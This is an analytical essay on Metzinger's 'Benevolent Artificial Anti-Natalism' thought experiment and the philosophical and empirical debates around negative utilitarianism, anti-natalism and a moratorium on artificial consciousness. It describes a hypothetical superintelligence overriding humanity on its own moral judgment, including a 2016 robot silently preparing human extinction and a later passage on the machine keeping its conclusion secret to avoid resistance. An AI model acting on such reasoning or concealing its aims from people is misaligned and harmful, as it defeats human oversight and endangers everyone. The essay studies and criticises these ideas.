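# Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism: Metzinger's thought experiment about a superintelligence that judges non-existence best for us

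## What is the scenario, and what did Metzinger want it to do?

Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN) is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence that fully respects human values, understands human minds better than humans do, and concludes that future conscious beings on Earth would be better off never existing. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger presented it in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), an essay published on 7 August of that year on Edge.org, a website where scientists and philosophers write for general readers. Metzinger was then professor of theoretical philosophy at the University of Mainz and had worked for decades on consciousness and the sense of self.

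The scenario's name combines two debates, one about anti-natalism and one about advanced AI. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence has negative value, so people should not have children. As Metzinger points out, anti-natalists generally do not want to kill anyone who already exists. Much in the scenario depends on this difference between not starting lives and ending them. In *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch put a working definition of superintelligence to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describing it as a mind that far outdoes human thinking in almost every field people care about. Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people value. Most writers who worry about superintelligence worry that its makers will fail at this. Metzinger supposes that they have succeeded and asks what might happen then.

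### The story

Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that keeps improving itself and has permanently overtaken humanity. It uses the internet and all of science as its database. People recognize that it knows more facts and reasons better about morality than they do, so they come to treat it as an authority on both. Metzinger also stipulates that it is benevolent, meaning that it "fully respects our interests and the axiology we originally gave to it" (an axiology is a theory of what is valuable), so the scenario contains no alignment problem. The machine advises politicians and helps to run society well.

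It also studies us and finds that conscious creatures suffer more often than they could discover for themselves, that their lives are almost never positive or even neutral on balance, and that our own values, once put in order, rank relieving suffering above promoting joy. It also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing. It concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of "all future self-conscious beings on this planet". Humans cannot see this because evolution has given them a drive to keep living under almost any circumstances, which Metzinger calls existence bias. The story ends with the sentence "The superintelligence decides to act benevolently."

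Metzinger never says what the act is. His wording would fit a machine that publishes its findings and waits for people to stop having children, or one that makes everyone infertile overnight. Painless killing fits less well, since the conclusion covers only beings who do not exist yet and the machine respects the interests of those who do, but the story does not expressly rule it out.

The rest of the essay leans towards persuasion. Metzinger imagines the machine "gently and kindly" pointing out its results, and later trying to convince us that it is time to "peacefully terminate the ugly biological bootstrap-phase on this planet". Yet he also predicts that humanity would immediately declare war on such a machine, which is hard to reconcile with everyone having accepted its moral authority. His description of anti-natalism is also ambiguous. He begins with people who refrain from procreation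 and ends with the statement that "humanity should peacefully end its own existence", which could mean a slow extinction through childlessness or something quicker.

### What Metzinger wanted from it

Metzinger offers the scenario as a "cognitive tool" that might keep the public debate about AI from becoming shallow. He gives it no probability or date and does not claim that it will ever come true. He wants to show that a rational and truly altruistic anti-natalism could arise in a superior moral agent as a new insight. He explicitly sets aside two familiar dangers: a machine that develops its own goals that conflict with human survival, and a machine that pursues the goals we gave it but produces results we neither foresaw nor wanted. He also wants to turn attention from machines back to people, to how evolution has built our minds and what our moral intuitions would commit us to if we took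 them seriously.

Metzinger also qualifies the phrase "moral authority". He does not believe in moral facts that hold independently of what anyone wants or values, and he says outright that normative sentences have no truth-values. His machine therefore starts from the intuitions we already have, for instance that pleasure is good and pain bad, and looks for the best way to make them consistent, without any privileged view of a higher moral realm.

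Daniel Dennett called stories of this sort "intuition pumps", thought experiments whose details lead the reader towards a particular intuition. He thought them useful but easy to abuse, and he recommended changing the details one at a time to see which ones produce the intuition. In BAAN, much of the effect comes from the verb "know". The machine "knows" that suffering is more frequent than we notice, and it "correctly concludes" that people cannot act in their own enlightened interest. Because nobody can know what is false, this wording puts the premises beyond dispute within the story, though they are ordinary claims that need evidence in the real world. Metzinger concedes that the first premise "might be false", and adds that meditation, new drugs or the machine itself could perhaps make it so.

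Conceivability is an easy standard to meet. Metzinger's scenario may well meet it, since the story seems to hold together, but that leaves open whether any sound argument supports the machine's conclusion. Metzinger asks for more than conceivability when he imagines the machine presenting its research and wonders "how would we argue against it?" That question only has force for a reader who thinks the premises might be true of the actual world.

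### The robot of 2016

An earlier version of the idea appears in the book chapter *Suffering* (Metzinger, 2016), which Metzinger was working on in January 2016, judging by the dates in its notes. The chapter lists six logically possible ways of reducing suffering. The first is to end existence, most bluntly by "painlessly and unexpectedly killing all sentient beings". Metzinger then mentions anti-natalism while describing a milder form. Someone who wants to reduce suffering in a population needs its cooperation, and so might respect the right to life of everyone already born while preventing further sentient beings from coming into existence.

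Metzinger introduces the robot a page later. Autonomous machines will face moral decisions that leave no time to wait for a human. His example is three driverless cars in a roundabout that detect an imminent collision with a deer and two human-driven cars, and have to negotiate how to keep the damage small. He thinks the best solution is to equip such machines with a formal system of values and a way of calculating with it. But if the designers lock those values so that the machine can never rewrite them, it can never become morally wiser.

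Suppose a machine's values are those of negative utilitarianism, the family of views on which reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. If its highest priority is to minimise involuntary suffering in all sentient beings, it may conclude that the surest method is to have no sentient beings. Metzinger calls this the "problem of the benevolent anti-natalist robot". He has in mind AI systems "silently preparing for the extermination of all human beings" and other sentient creatures, for purely ethical reasons. The label fits poorly, because anti-natalism opposes creating new beings and this robot would kill existing ones. In 2016 Metzinger wrote that it would probably be in our own interest to keep such machines from ever concluding that no sentient beings should exist.

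The designers of the 2016 robot gave it a negative utilitarian goal, so a reader who dislikes the outcome can blame them for picking the wrong ethical theory. In the 2017 Edge essay, nobody gives the superintelligence that goal. It starts from human values, among which maximising happiness ranks very high, and works out that those same values rank minimising suffering even higher. If this derivation is sound, the reader can no longer blame the designers.

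A second change is that the Edge essay presents Metzinger's own views as the superintelligence's findings. In *Suffering*, published the year before, Metzinger introduces the priority of suffering over happiness as an "unargued background assumption". He also says that suffering is not the mirror image of happiness, because it carries an urgency for change that happiness lacks, and that most people find it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a happy person happier. The Edge essay repeats these claims in nearly the same sentences, but as discoveries made by the "best analytical philosopher that has ever existed". The claims may be right, but the superintelligence's brilliance is no extra evidence for them.

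### The German version

On 2 December 2017 the Zurich newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* printed an edited German version, Metzinger (2017), *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* ("The compassionate superintelligence that creates evil"). The story is the same, and despite the title, the text never calls the machine's conclusion evil. Metzinger also states explicitly what he had only implied in English, that anti-natalists think procreation is wrong because it adds to the total suffering in the world.

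He also proposes a new use for the scenario, as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we find no trace of other technological civilisations if the universe probably contains many. Metzinger makes the suggestion in one sentence and does not develop it. Presumably he means that advanced civilisations build moral superintelligences and then die out, whether or not they accept the machines' verdict. This would explain the lack of traces only if it happened almost everywhere and the machines disappeared too. In both versions, Metzinger says that a fully rational superintelligence would have no difficulty ending its own existence. But a machine that cared about suffering on other planets would have a reason to keep existing and to travel, and astronomers might then notice it.

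Metzinger also adds a brief but more troubling remark. After predicting that humanity would declare total war on the machine, he says that the superintelligence would of course know about this risk in advance, but he doesn't develop the point. A machine that foresaw the war and still meant to act on its conclusion would have a motive to keep that conclusion secret, much as the 2016 robot made its preparations in silence. Such secrecy is hard to reconcile with the gentle adviser in the rest of the essay.

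### The policy he does advocate

In both versions of the essay, Metzinger recommends that nobody create artificial consciousness, or even risk doing so. Neither version asks anyone to stop having children. In *What If They Need To Suffer?* (2015), where he sketched how one might build a suffering machine, he had already written that he was "strictly against even risking this". In *Splendor and misery of self-models* (Metzinger, Limanowski and Millière, 2018), an interview from the year after the Edge essay, he repeated his written recommendation to the European Parliament that the EU ban such research on its territory and seek international agreements.

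The fullest statement is Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*. It calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. The argument is simple:

1. One should never risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons.
2. Conscious machines might bring about an "explosion" of suffering. Nobody can calculate that risk at present, because we have no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to any hardware, but the harm could be dramatic and irreversible.
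3. So we should not run the risk, and we should put resources into reducing our ignorance.

In Metzinger's view, biological evolution was the first explosion of suffering, and software that copies itself could cause a second, larger one. He gives four conditions for suffering, and blocking any one of them would prevent it. The system must be conscious, it must have a conscious model of itself, and states with a negative value must enter that model. It must also be unable to recognise the model as a model, so that it cannot distance itself from the pain. The ban would run until 2050, though better knowledge could shorten or extend it.

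Metzinger told Dello-Iacovo (2022), in *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development*, that his intuition was that conscious machines would not arrive soon, but that breakthroughs such as nuclear fission had surprised the people who made them. He also knew of at least four research groups that had said, more or less bluntly, that they would build one if they could.

The moratorium would not prevent BAAN, because it would ban conscious machines and an unconscious one could reach the same verdict. In the 2021 paper, Metzinger lists artificial moral agents, machines that form and justify ethical judgements, as a danger separate from artificial suffering. He writes that such an agent apparently need not be conscious, and it need not be superintelligent. It could outdo every human ethicist just by working faster and having far more data, including data on what makes animals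 and people suffer. Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, and he reports that the group deliberately cut artificial moral agents, artificial suffering and runaway machine intelligence from its final documents. He blames mainly industrial lobbyists, who saw such topics as bad for their marketing.

Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, objects that the case for the ban rests on a category mistake, which means giving a thing a property that only things of another kind can have, as in "the number two is blue". In his reading, Metzinger assumes "cognitive equivalence", meaning that any conscious system, whatever it is made of, will have the same capacities as a human being, including the capacity to suffer. On this reading, Metzinger reasons from animals, which exist, to conscious machines, which we can only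 imagine, and then to predictions about real machines. Krzanowski doesn't object to this as speculation, only as grounds for a worldwide ban, and he endorses the general warning against uncontrolled AI development.

Metzinger answers much of this in his 2021 paper. He says that we can easily conceive of self-conscious beings who do not suffer, describes designs that might achieve this, and allows that the number of conscious machines may stay at zero for centuries. His case for a moratorium requires only that machines might suffer, not that they would be just like us. "This machine is in pain" would be a category mistake, like calling a number blue, only if we already knew that consciousness requires being alive, which is the point in dispute.

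Krzanowski's remaining objection is about precaution. He grants "some truth" to playing safe in a state of ignorance, but he thinks that ignorance should encourage careful research and that nobody tries to halt other risky AI work on such grounds. The second claim was already out of date when he published it, because in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had released an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The first claim is stronger, since Metzinger himself wants research into what suffering is, though he admits that this research could produce the first machine that suffers.

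In a note, Krzanowski credits the logician Jan Woleński with the objection that bears most directly on BAAN, which is that by the same argument we should stop having children. Every birth adds some suffering to the world, so the first premise of the moratorium, taken by itself, applies to having children as well as to creating conscious machines. The second premise separates the two cases to some degree, since one more child is not an incalculable and irreversible explosion of suffering. In *Suffering*, Metzinger had noticed that many people have different intuitions about the two cases, and that some who would never accept anti-natalism for humans feel drawn to "antinatalism for self-conscious machines". He may not see the comparison with children as much of a problem for his argument. He told Andrea Hiott in *Pure Consciousness with Thomas Metzinger*, a podcast episode released on 31 December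 2025, that he was "not so sure if life is a good thing", given how much pain evolution has brought into the world.

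## How does the machine get from our values to our non-existence?

Metzinger tells the machine's reasoning as a story, which makes it hard to see which step depends on which. As an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. One of our highest values is to maximise happiness in all sentient beings.
2. Conscious creatures suffer much more often than they could ever discover for themselves (the hidden-suffering premise).
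3. Biological creatures almost never achieve a positive or even a neutral life balance (the negative-balance premise).
4. Suffering is not the mirror image of happiness. It is more urgent, and our moral intuitions reflect this (the asymmetry).
5. So we hold, without realising it, an even higher value, which is to minimise suffering.
6. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
7. So non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

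The hidden-suffering premise is the only one that Metzinger says "might be false". This is an odd choice, because the premise does not show that anyone's life is bad. If a woman believes that a tenth of her waking hours are unpleasant and the true figure is a fifth, she suffers twice as much as she thinks, but she may still have a good life. To conclude that her life is bad, the machine needs the much stronger negative-balance premise. Metzinger seems to conflate the two, since right after his concession he discusses ways of giving our lives "a positive overall balance". The hidden-suffering premise can, however, explain why people who say they are glad to be alive might be mistaken.

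The conclusion also covers more than the premises do. "Almost never" leaves room for some good lives, but the machine's verdict is about all future self-conscious beings. Metzinger doesn't say how the machine gets from one to the other. It could argue that every birth is a bad bet because nobody can tell in advance which children will have good lives. Or it could give suffering so much weight that the good lives don't change its verdict.

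### Why suffering might count for more

In his 2016 chapter, Metzinger bases the asymmetry between suffering and happiness on what suffering feels like. Suffering comes with an "urgency of change" that most happiness lacks, because people who are enjoying themselves rarely feel a strong need to be even happier. He suspects that much of what we call happiness is only relief from this urgency.

He adds two other marks of suffering. One is loss of control. Pain fixes a person's attention on the part that hurts, and people with depression or insomnia cannot stop unwanted thoughts. The other is damage to the sense of self. In Metzinger's theory, the brain's model of the self helps control the whole organism and tracks whether the organism is intact, so when the model starts to break down, the organism is usually in serious danger.

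Metzinger then connects these feelings to ethics through the common intuition that helping those who suffer comes first. The intuition is hard to deny, but it supports less than he needs. It could equally be explained by the view that help matters more the worse off someone is, which is a view about whom to help first. Urgency is also different from importance. A pebble in a walker's shoe needs attention more urgently than the view from the hill, but it doesn't make the walk a mistake. And the intuition is about people who already exist, so someone can hold it without having any opinion on whether there should be people at all.

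### The arithmetic

Let H stand for all the happiness in a life, S for all the suffering, and k for the weight of a unit of suffering relative to a unit of happiness. The value of the life is then H − kS. Never existing has a value of 0, because it contains neither. Here are three invented lives:

| Life | Value at k = 1 | Value at k = 1.5 | Value at k = 2 | Weight at which the value is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
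| H = 60, S = 40 | +20 | 0 | −20 | 1.5 |
| H = 40, S = 60 | −20 | −50 | −80 | 0.67 |
| H = 95, S = 5 | +90 | +87.5 | +85 | 19 |

The life with more suffering than happiness is worse than nothing even at k = 1. If nearly all lives are like that, the machine does not need the asymmetry, and a utilitarian who counts joy and pain equally would agree with it. The life with 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering is worth starting at k = 1 but not at k = 2, so the answer depends on how much weight suffering gets. Even the very happy life is worse than nothing once k passes 19.

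If suffering has absolute priority, no amount of happiness can make up for it, and a life with a single toothache is worse than no life. The argument then needs neither empirical premise, since nobody disputes that every human life contains some pain. Metzinger asks whether the machine would give suffering "an absolute or a relative priority" and leaves the question open. In the German version (Metzinger 2017), the machine's most important goal is to reduce suffering, which is compatible with either kind of priority.

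The EA Forum's reference entry *Negative utilitarianism* lists the main positions. On weak versions, enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering, as with any finite k. On strong versions it never can, though some of these still use happiness to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering, while others give it no value at all. On a threshold version, happiness can outweigh ordinary troubles but not suffering beyond a certain point.

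It is unclear whether the "life balance" in Metzinger's story already gives suffering extra weight. He mentions the Swiss philosopher Bruno Contestabile's hypothesis that no possible world has positive total welfare. Metzinger explains that people without our bias towards existence would give suffering much more weight than surveys do, and he says the machine has discovered this. That suggests the balance is already weighted, in which case adding the asymmetry would count the same consideration twice.

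The formula also assumes that somebody can measure H and S. Knutsson (2016) points out that weights are only straightforward if happiness and suffering share one ratio scale, with a true zero, on which one can call a joy twice as large as a pain. The measurement must also be free of value judgements, and he finds it plausible that it is not. One observer might record 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering in a life and apply a weight of 1.5 to the suffering. Another might record 60 of each in the same life and apply no extra weight. Both arrive at zero, and there may be no fact about which of them measured correctly. Knutsson says this is just as much a problem for people who want to weigh happiness and suffering equally.

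The same difficulty affects a thought experiment from David Benatar, the best-known philosophical defender of anti-natalism. In an interview, Farsight's *The Case for Anti-Natalism*, he imagines offering people 23 hours of the most sublime pleasure in exchange for one hour of the worst pain. He says most would refuse, though he cites no survey. If an hour of the pain is as intense as an hour of the pleasure, those who refuse weigh suffering more than 23 times as heavily as pleasure. But perhaps the worst pain is far more intense than the best pleasure, in which case they may be weighing the two equally.

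Metzinger proposes that the smallest unit of suffering is a single moment in which a being has an unpleasant experience and identifies with it, and he wants to minimise how often such moments occur. Simply counting them would give a moment of boredom the same weight as a moment of agony, so the machine would also need some measure of intensity. He admits that finding the right units is an unsolved problem.

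### Is non-existence the only remedy?

Suppose the machine is right that nearly all lives are bad on balance. It still has to show that nothing short of non-existence would help, and Metzinger's own account of suffering gives it several other things to try. His four conditions for suffering were consciousness, a conscious model of oneself, negative states in that model, and an inability to recognise it as a model. He claims only that each is necessary, not that the four together are enough, but removing any one of them would still end suffering. The six options in his 2016 chapter are:

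1. End existence, either by killing all sentient beings or by preventing new ones.
2. End consciousness, leaving a world of "zombies" that behave as before and feel nothing.
3. End self-consciousness, so that experiences continue but belong to nobody.
4. End all preferences, so that nothing can frustrate them. Metzinger calls the result "choiceless awareness".
5. Let beings see their model of themselves as a model. Cravings and disappointments would still arise, but nobody would identify with them.
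6. Widen identification until it takes in consciousness as a whole, which would leave no individual point of view to suffer from.

Metzinger rules out satisfying everyone's preferences as an option because bodies decay and no satisfaction lasts, and because he thinks good moments cannot make up for bad ones in any simple way.

Only the first option requires that nobody exists, and the last four leave conscious beings in the world. For a being that never suffers, S is zero, so the value of its life is H, which cannot fall below zero however large k is. Even someone who gives suffering absolute priority can at most rank non-existence equal to such a life. Metzinger writes that, for a negative utilitarian, a moment with neither pleasure nor suffering is "perfect and desirable".

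In Scenario 2 of the Edge essay, people might change their brains, perhaps with the machine's help, until their lives are good on balance, or move beyond pleasure and pain into a selfless awareness. This is consistent with the machine's reasoning, because it decides to minimise suffering "given its current environment", and a better environment could change the decision. At the end of the essay, Metzinger imagines the machine telling us that only Scenario 1, the peaceful end of conscious life on Earth, is justifiable, but he gives no argument that would rule out Scenario 2.

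Metzinger thinks Scenario 2 is incomplete because even if all 7.3 billion people became "vegan Buddhas", there would still be a vast number of self-conscious wild animals, which probably even a superintelligence could not liberate. He says in *Suffering* that their suffering exceeds ours by many orders of magnitude.

This is a real gap in Scenario 2, but human extinction does not fill it. One consideration in *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) is that if only humans died out, there would be room for more suffering wild animals and nobody left to help them. Anyone worried about wild animals therefore has a reason to keep some capable beings around. The machine could help the animals itself, but then it would need to stop them from breeding across the whole planet without being able to ask for their consent, and this is not obviously easier than making their lives better.

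Benatar has a different reply to hopes of this kind. When the Farsight interviewer asked about an implant that removes pain, he compared it to anaesthesia. For hundreds of thousands of years, people had children who would face amputations and tooth extractions without it. He doubts that an ancient optimist could have justified those births by predicting that anaesthesia would come one day. This is a good argument against relying on a distant cure. But Metzinger's machine is already more capable than all of humanity, so the cure might be near. In that case, Benatar's reply supports a pause in births more than a permanent end to them.

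### From not starting lives to ending them

The machine's conclusion is about future beings, but much of its reasoning also applies to living ones. Nobody suffers from being dead or from never having lived. If the rest of a man's life contains 20 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, its value at k = 1 is −10, while a painless death now scores 0. The formula leaves out the fact that he is already alive and wants to go on living.

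The moderate version in Metzinger's 2016 chapter spares everyone already born, but mostly for the practical reason that a negative utilitarian needs people's cooperation and so has to adapt to their strong drive to keep existing. A superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation, in which case this reason would no longer apply. The living have better protection in the Edge essay, because the machine there respects our interests, which for most people include staying alive.

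Benatar relies on the same kind of interest to distinguish starting a life from continuing one, since a person who already exists has a stake in going on. He rejects coercive policies and would like humanity to phase itself out slowly and voluntarily. He expects the last generation to be miserable, but he compares having children for its sake to a Ponzi scheme, in which each suffering generation needs a new one to spare it that misery.

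Whether his distinction can restrain the machine depends on how much an interest in living counts. If the negative-balance premise is true of most people's remaining years, death would spare them more than it takes. To condemn painless killing in such cases, one has to say that a person's interest in living, or right to live, matters in addition to happiness and suffering. That is plausible, but it adds something to H − kS, and anyone who adds it should ask whether other things, such as knowledge or love, belong there too.

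### Who would be better off?

Metzinger's machine acts in the interest of future beings, but if it succeeds there will be no such beings, so it is hard to see whom it has helped. The premise that nobody can suffer from not existing does not answer this, because nobody can enjoy not existing or feel relieved by it either.

Benatar offers an answer that does not depend on how bad life is. As Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), restates it, the argument has four claims:

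1. Pain is bad when it occurs.
2. Pleasure is good when it occurs.
3. When pain is missing, that is good, even if there is nobody to enjoy being free of it.
4. When pleasure is missing, that is bad only if somebody is deprived of it.

Never existing has an advantage over existing with respect to pain, by the first and third claims. Existing has no corresponding advantage with respect to pleasure, because the missing pleasure deprives nobody. So coming into existence is always a harm, even for someone with 95 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. Benatar's asymmetry concerns what follows when pain or pleasure is absent, whereas Metzinger's concerns how suffering and joy feel and how much they matter.

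When Benatar calls an absence good even though nobody exists to benefit from it, he means that it is better than the alternative, judged by the interests of the person who would otherwise exist. He also argues that his asymmetry explains several judgements that many people share. One is that we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. Another is that it makes sense to avoid having a child because the child would suffer, but it is strange to have one for the child's own benefit. Similarly, parents can regret having a suffering child for that child's sake, but nobody can regret not having a happy child for that child's sake. Finally, we are sad about distant people who suffer, but we do not mourn the happy people who might have lived on uninhabited islands.

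Benatar's argument is weak because he changes his standard of comparison halfway through. He judges the missing pain by the interests the person would have had, and by those interests its absence is an improvement. But he sets those interests aside when he judges the missing pleasure, on the grounds that nobody is there to miss it. One could make the opposite switch and argue that any life containing a single pleasure is a benefit, because the pleasure is good for the person who exists and the absence of pain is no benefit to a person who does not. That argument is plainly bad, which casts doubt on Benatar's as well.

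Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts all four of Benatar's claims but rejects his conclusion. Draper holds that pain is bad unconditionally, but that pleasure has value only if the person exists at some time. This gives two sets of standards, and Draper would apply both. At k = 1, the life with 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering comes out at +20 if the person exists, because both count, and at −40 if the person never exists, because only the suffering counts. Since the two results disagree, Draper calls such a life and never existing incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Draper prefers this approach because it fits the common judgement that a very good life is not worse than never having lived.

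Draper's method defeats Benatar's claim about happy lives, but Metzinger's machine would not need Benatar's argument if the negative-balance premise were true. A life with 40 units of happiness and 60 of suffering scores −20 by one set of standards and −60 by the other, and both results favour never existing. The machine could also argue only that the world would contain less suffering, but it could then no longer claim to be acting in the interest of future beings.

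### The benevolent world-exploder

A second objection is that anyone who puts suffering first is committed to mass killing. R. N. Smart raised it in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) against the philosopher Karl Popper, who had proposed replacing the goal of the greatest happiness with that of the least avoidable suffering. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. The people alive today would certainly suffer somewhat before they died naturally, and using the weapon would prevent that suffering, so a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thinks we would rightly call this wicked.

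Smart recognises that Popper might defend himself by appealing to his principles of tolerance and resistance to tyranny, both of which the "benevolent world-exploder" might violate. He replies that these principles matter mainly because tyranny causes misery in the long run, and nobody would be left to suffer after the explosion. In a footnote he suggests that conscious experience may be so remarkable that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it, but he finds the metaphysics of this feeling "odd".

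Smart's case applies directly to the robot of 2016, but less directly to the Edge essay, in which the machine's conclusion is about beings who do not exist yet. His argument also depends on a strong form of negative utilitarianism. If suffering counts only twice as much as happiness, for example, the ruler should spare a population whose future contains three times as much happiness as suffering.

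Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally, faces objections at least as serious. If the future will contain more suffering than happiness, a classical utilitarian should also kill everyone painlessly, given the chance and no better option. If the future will be good, the theory still makes it right to kill us all and replace us with happier beings, such as sentient machines, when doing so would raise total well-being slightly. This would be true even if we were living in a paradise without any suffering, which a negative utilitarian would have no reason to attack. Knutsson finds killing for extra happiness harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering, which at least resembles putting an injured animal out of its misery.

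According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson acknowledges that many of the usual objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against classical utilitarianism and so do little to decide between the two. He offers new counterexamples that he believes have no such counterparts, but the reply argues that they do.

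Knutsson is comparing the two theories, which does not make the world-exploder's act any less wicked. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed can reject both theories, at least as complete accounts of morality. But Knutsson's reply shows that we cannot answer BAAN simply by giving the machine a classical utilitarian theory instead of a negative one. If the negative-balance premise is true and nothing can improve future lives, the classical machine reaches the same verdict at k = 1. If the premise is false, the classical theory may still favor replacing us with something happier.

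## Is life worse than it seems to those who live it?

Metzinger has a little evidence of his own about how people's lives feel from moment to moment, from two pilot studies at the University of Mainz. The studies began with a thought experiment. Suppose there is a life after death that lasts forever but contains no new experiences. Instead, you choose moments from your present life, and they replay in random order. How many would you choose?

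### The eternal playlist

In *Suffering*, Metzinger describes a study in which a server sent each of a group of advanced philosophy students ten text messages a day, at random times, for seven days. Whenever the phone vibrated, the student decided whether the moment just before was worth keeping for an afterlife. Students kept between 0 and 36 moments over the week, with an average of 11.8, which Metzinger gives as almost 31 per cent. A second study left out the afterlife and asked whether the students would like to relive the last moment in this life. They said yes to just over 28 per cent of the moments.

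Metzinger says that these data "cannot count as significant" and that philosophy students are not a representative sample. He doesn't say how many took part. Each student received 70 signals, but 11.8 out of 70 is only 17 per cent, so to get 31 per cent the students must have answered about 38 signals each on average. The missing answers could have raised or lowered the result, because a student might ignore the phone during a good conversation or on a terrible day.

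A bigger problem is that "not worth reliving" does not mean "worse than nothing". On an eternal playlist, every fairly good moment takes time away from the best ones, so a sensible student would turn down many pleasant moments. Metzinger sees this difficulty, since he asks whether one could choose only the single best moment and repeat it. The second version does not involve eternity, but the alternative to reliving a moment is presumably having a new one, and few people want to repeat a pleasant bus ride. Neither version had the students compare a moment with no experience at all, which is the comparison the negative-balance premise needs.

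The students' reactions are more helpful to Metzinger. Their low scores surprised all of them, so they had apparently expected to like more of their moments. Many then explained the scores away. One said that a doctoral dissertation adds more value to life than passing feelings do, and others said that only the peaks matter, or that most of their moments were neutral. Metzinger calls these explanations "cognitive confabulations". Some of them may be, but many philosophers who weren't trying to explain a low score also hold that a good life is more than a high proportion of good moments.

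Metzinger also questions the reports of the students who called most of their moments neutral. He thinks truly neutral moments are rare, and that people often use the word for mild boredom, slight discomfort or a vague worry they have long since given up trying to change. He writes, "We report 'neutral', but what we actually mean is 'default'." He may well be right, but if most bad moments are this mild, counting them is a poor way to judge whether a life is good overall, because a few minutes of real delight might make up for an hour of faint boredom.

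### What larger studies found

Psychologists have used the same method on far more people. Trampe, Quoidbach and Taquet (2015), in *Emotions in Everyday Life*, collected 65,721 reports from 11,572 users of a free French-language phone app. At random times, the app showed a list of nine positive and nine negative emotions, and users ticked the ones they were feeling. They reported only positive emotions 41 per cent of the time, only negative ones 16 per cent, both 33 per cent, and neither 10 per cent. Joy was the most common emotion, at 35 per cent, but anxiety came third, at 29 per cent.

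Trampe and colleagues write that people felt positive emotions 2.5 times as often as negative ones. That is about the ratio of moments with only positive emotions (41 per cent) to moments with only negative ones (16 per cent), which leaves out moments with both. If we include mixed moments, people felt something positive 74 per cent of the time and something negative 49 per cent, a ratio of only 1.5. Negative emotion in about half of all sampled moments is a lot, perhaps more than most people would guess, so the hidden-suffering premise may be right about many of us.

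The negative-balance premise has less support. If Metzinger is right about neutral moments, and the whole 10 per cent counts as bad, then 26 per cent of moments are bad and 41 per cent are good. Nearly three quarters of the mixed moments would still have to be bad on balance for the bad moments to outnumber the good ones.

These figures have weaknesses. The users were volunteers, three quarters of the sample were women, and a tick does not measure how strong a feeling is. The list also counts alertness and hope as positive emotions but leaves out tiredness, physical pain and boredom, which is one of Metzinger's main examples of everyday suffering.

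The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger proposed the U-index, which takes some account of the strength of feelings. It is the share of time that people spend in an unpleasant state, meaning one in which their strongest feeling is negative. Ayuso-Mateos, Miret and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience*, used it with 47,222 adults in seven countries. Most participants went through part of the previous day, activity by activity, and rated two positive and five negative feelings for each. The average U-index was 10 per cent in South Africa and Spain, 13 in China, 14 in Ghana, 28 in Mexico and Russia, and 33 in India.

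So even in India, people's strongest feeling was not a negative one for about two thirds of the time. If we treat all of that time as pleasant, and as intense as the unpleasant time, suffering would have to count twice as much as happiness to bring the average down to zero in India, and nine times as much in Spain.

The participants were 58 years old on average and lived at home, so the study missed long-term hospital patients and prisoners, whose lives may be much worse. Participants' experiences also varied widely around the averages. In every country, some people reported that most of the time they described was unpleasant, though each described at most one day. Lives with a negative balance may therefore be fairly common, but the premise is that almost every life has one.

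In *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* (2016), participants rated their everyday feelings in 10,667 reports, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("to a large extent"). Happiness averaged 2.05, tiredness 1.83, sadness 1.34, fear 1.12 and anger 1.11. Metzinger says that human suffering is rarely dramatic, and these averages suggest that the same is true of happiness.

### Wild animals

The negative-balance premise covers all biological creatures, so it might still be true of most of them even if people are doing fairly well. Metzinger relies here on Brian Tomasik's essay *The Importance of Wild Animal Suffering* (2015). Tomasik argues mainly from numbers. Wild animals vastly outnumber people, and many species have hundreds or thousands of young, most of which soon starve or get eaten. This is a good reason to think wild animals suffer an enormous amount. But the premise is about the balance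 of suffering and enjoyment, and they might also enjoy an enormous amount.

In 1995, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that suffering must exceed enjoyment. In his model, an animal that reproduces gets enjoyment E, an animal that fails gets suffering S, and there are n failures for every success. Producing either feeling uses the organism's resources, with diminishing returns. Evolution makes the gap between reward and punishment as large as it can with fixed resources, so it maximises E(C_E) + S(C_S) subject to C_E + nC_S = M, where C_E and C_S are the resources used for the two feelings and M is the total available. The solution satisfies nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S).

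When failure is common, punishing it becomes expensive, so each failing animal suffers less relative to the enjoyment of a successful one. Ng thought that this reduction could never make up for the larger number of sufferers. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found that he had made a mistake. The answer depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose the feeling produced equals the cost raised to some power a between 0 and 1. Then E = n^(a/(1−a)) × S. With eight failures per success and one unit of suffering per failure, the results are as follows:

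| Power a | Enjoyment of the one success | Total suffering of the eight failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3/4 | 512 | 8 |

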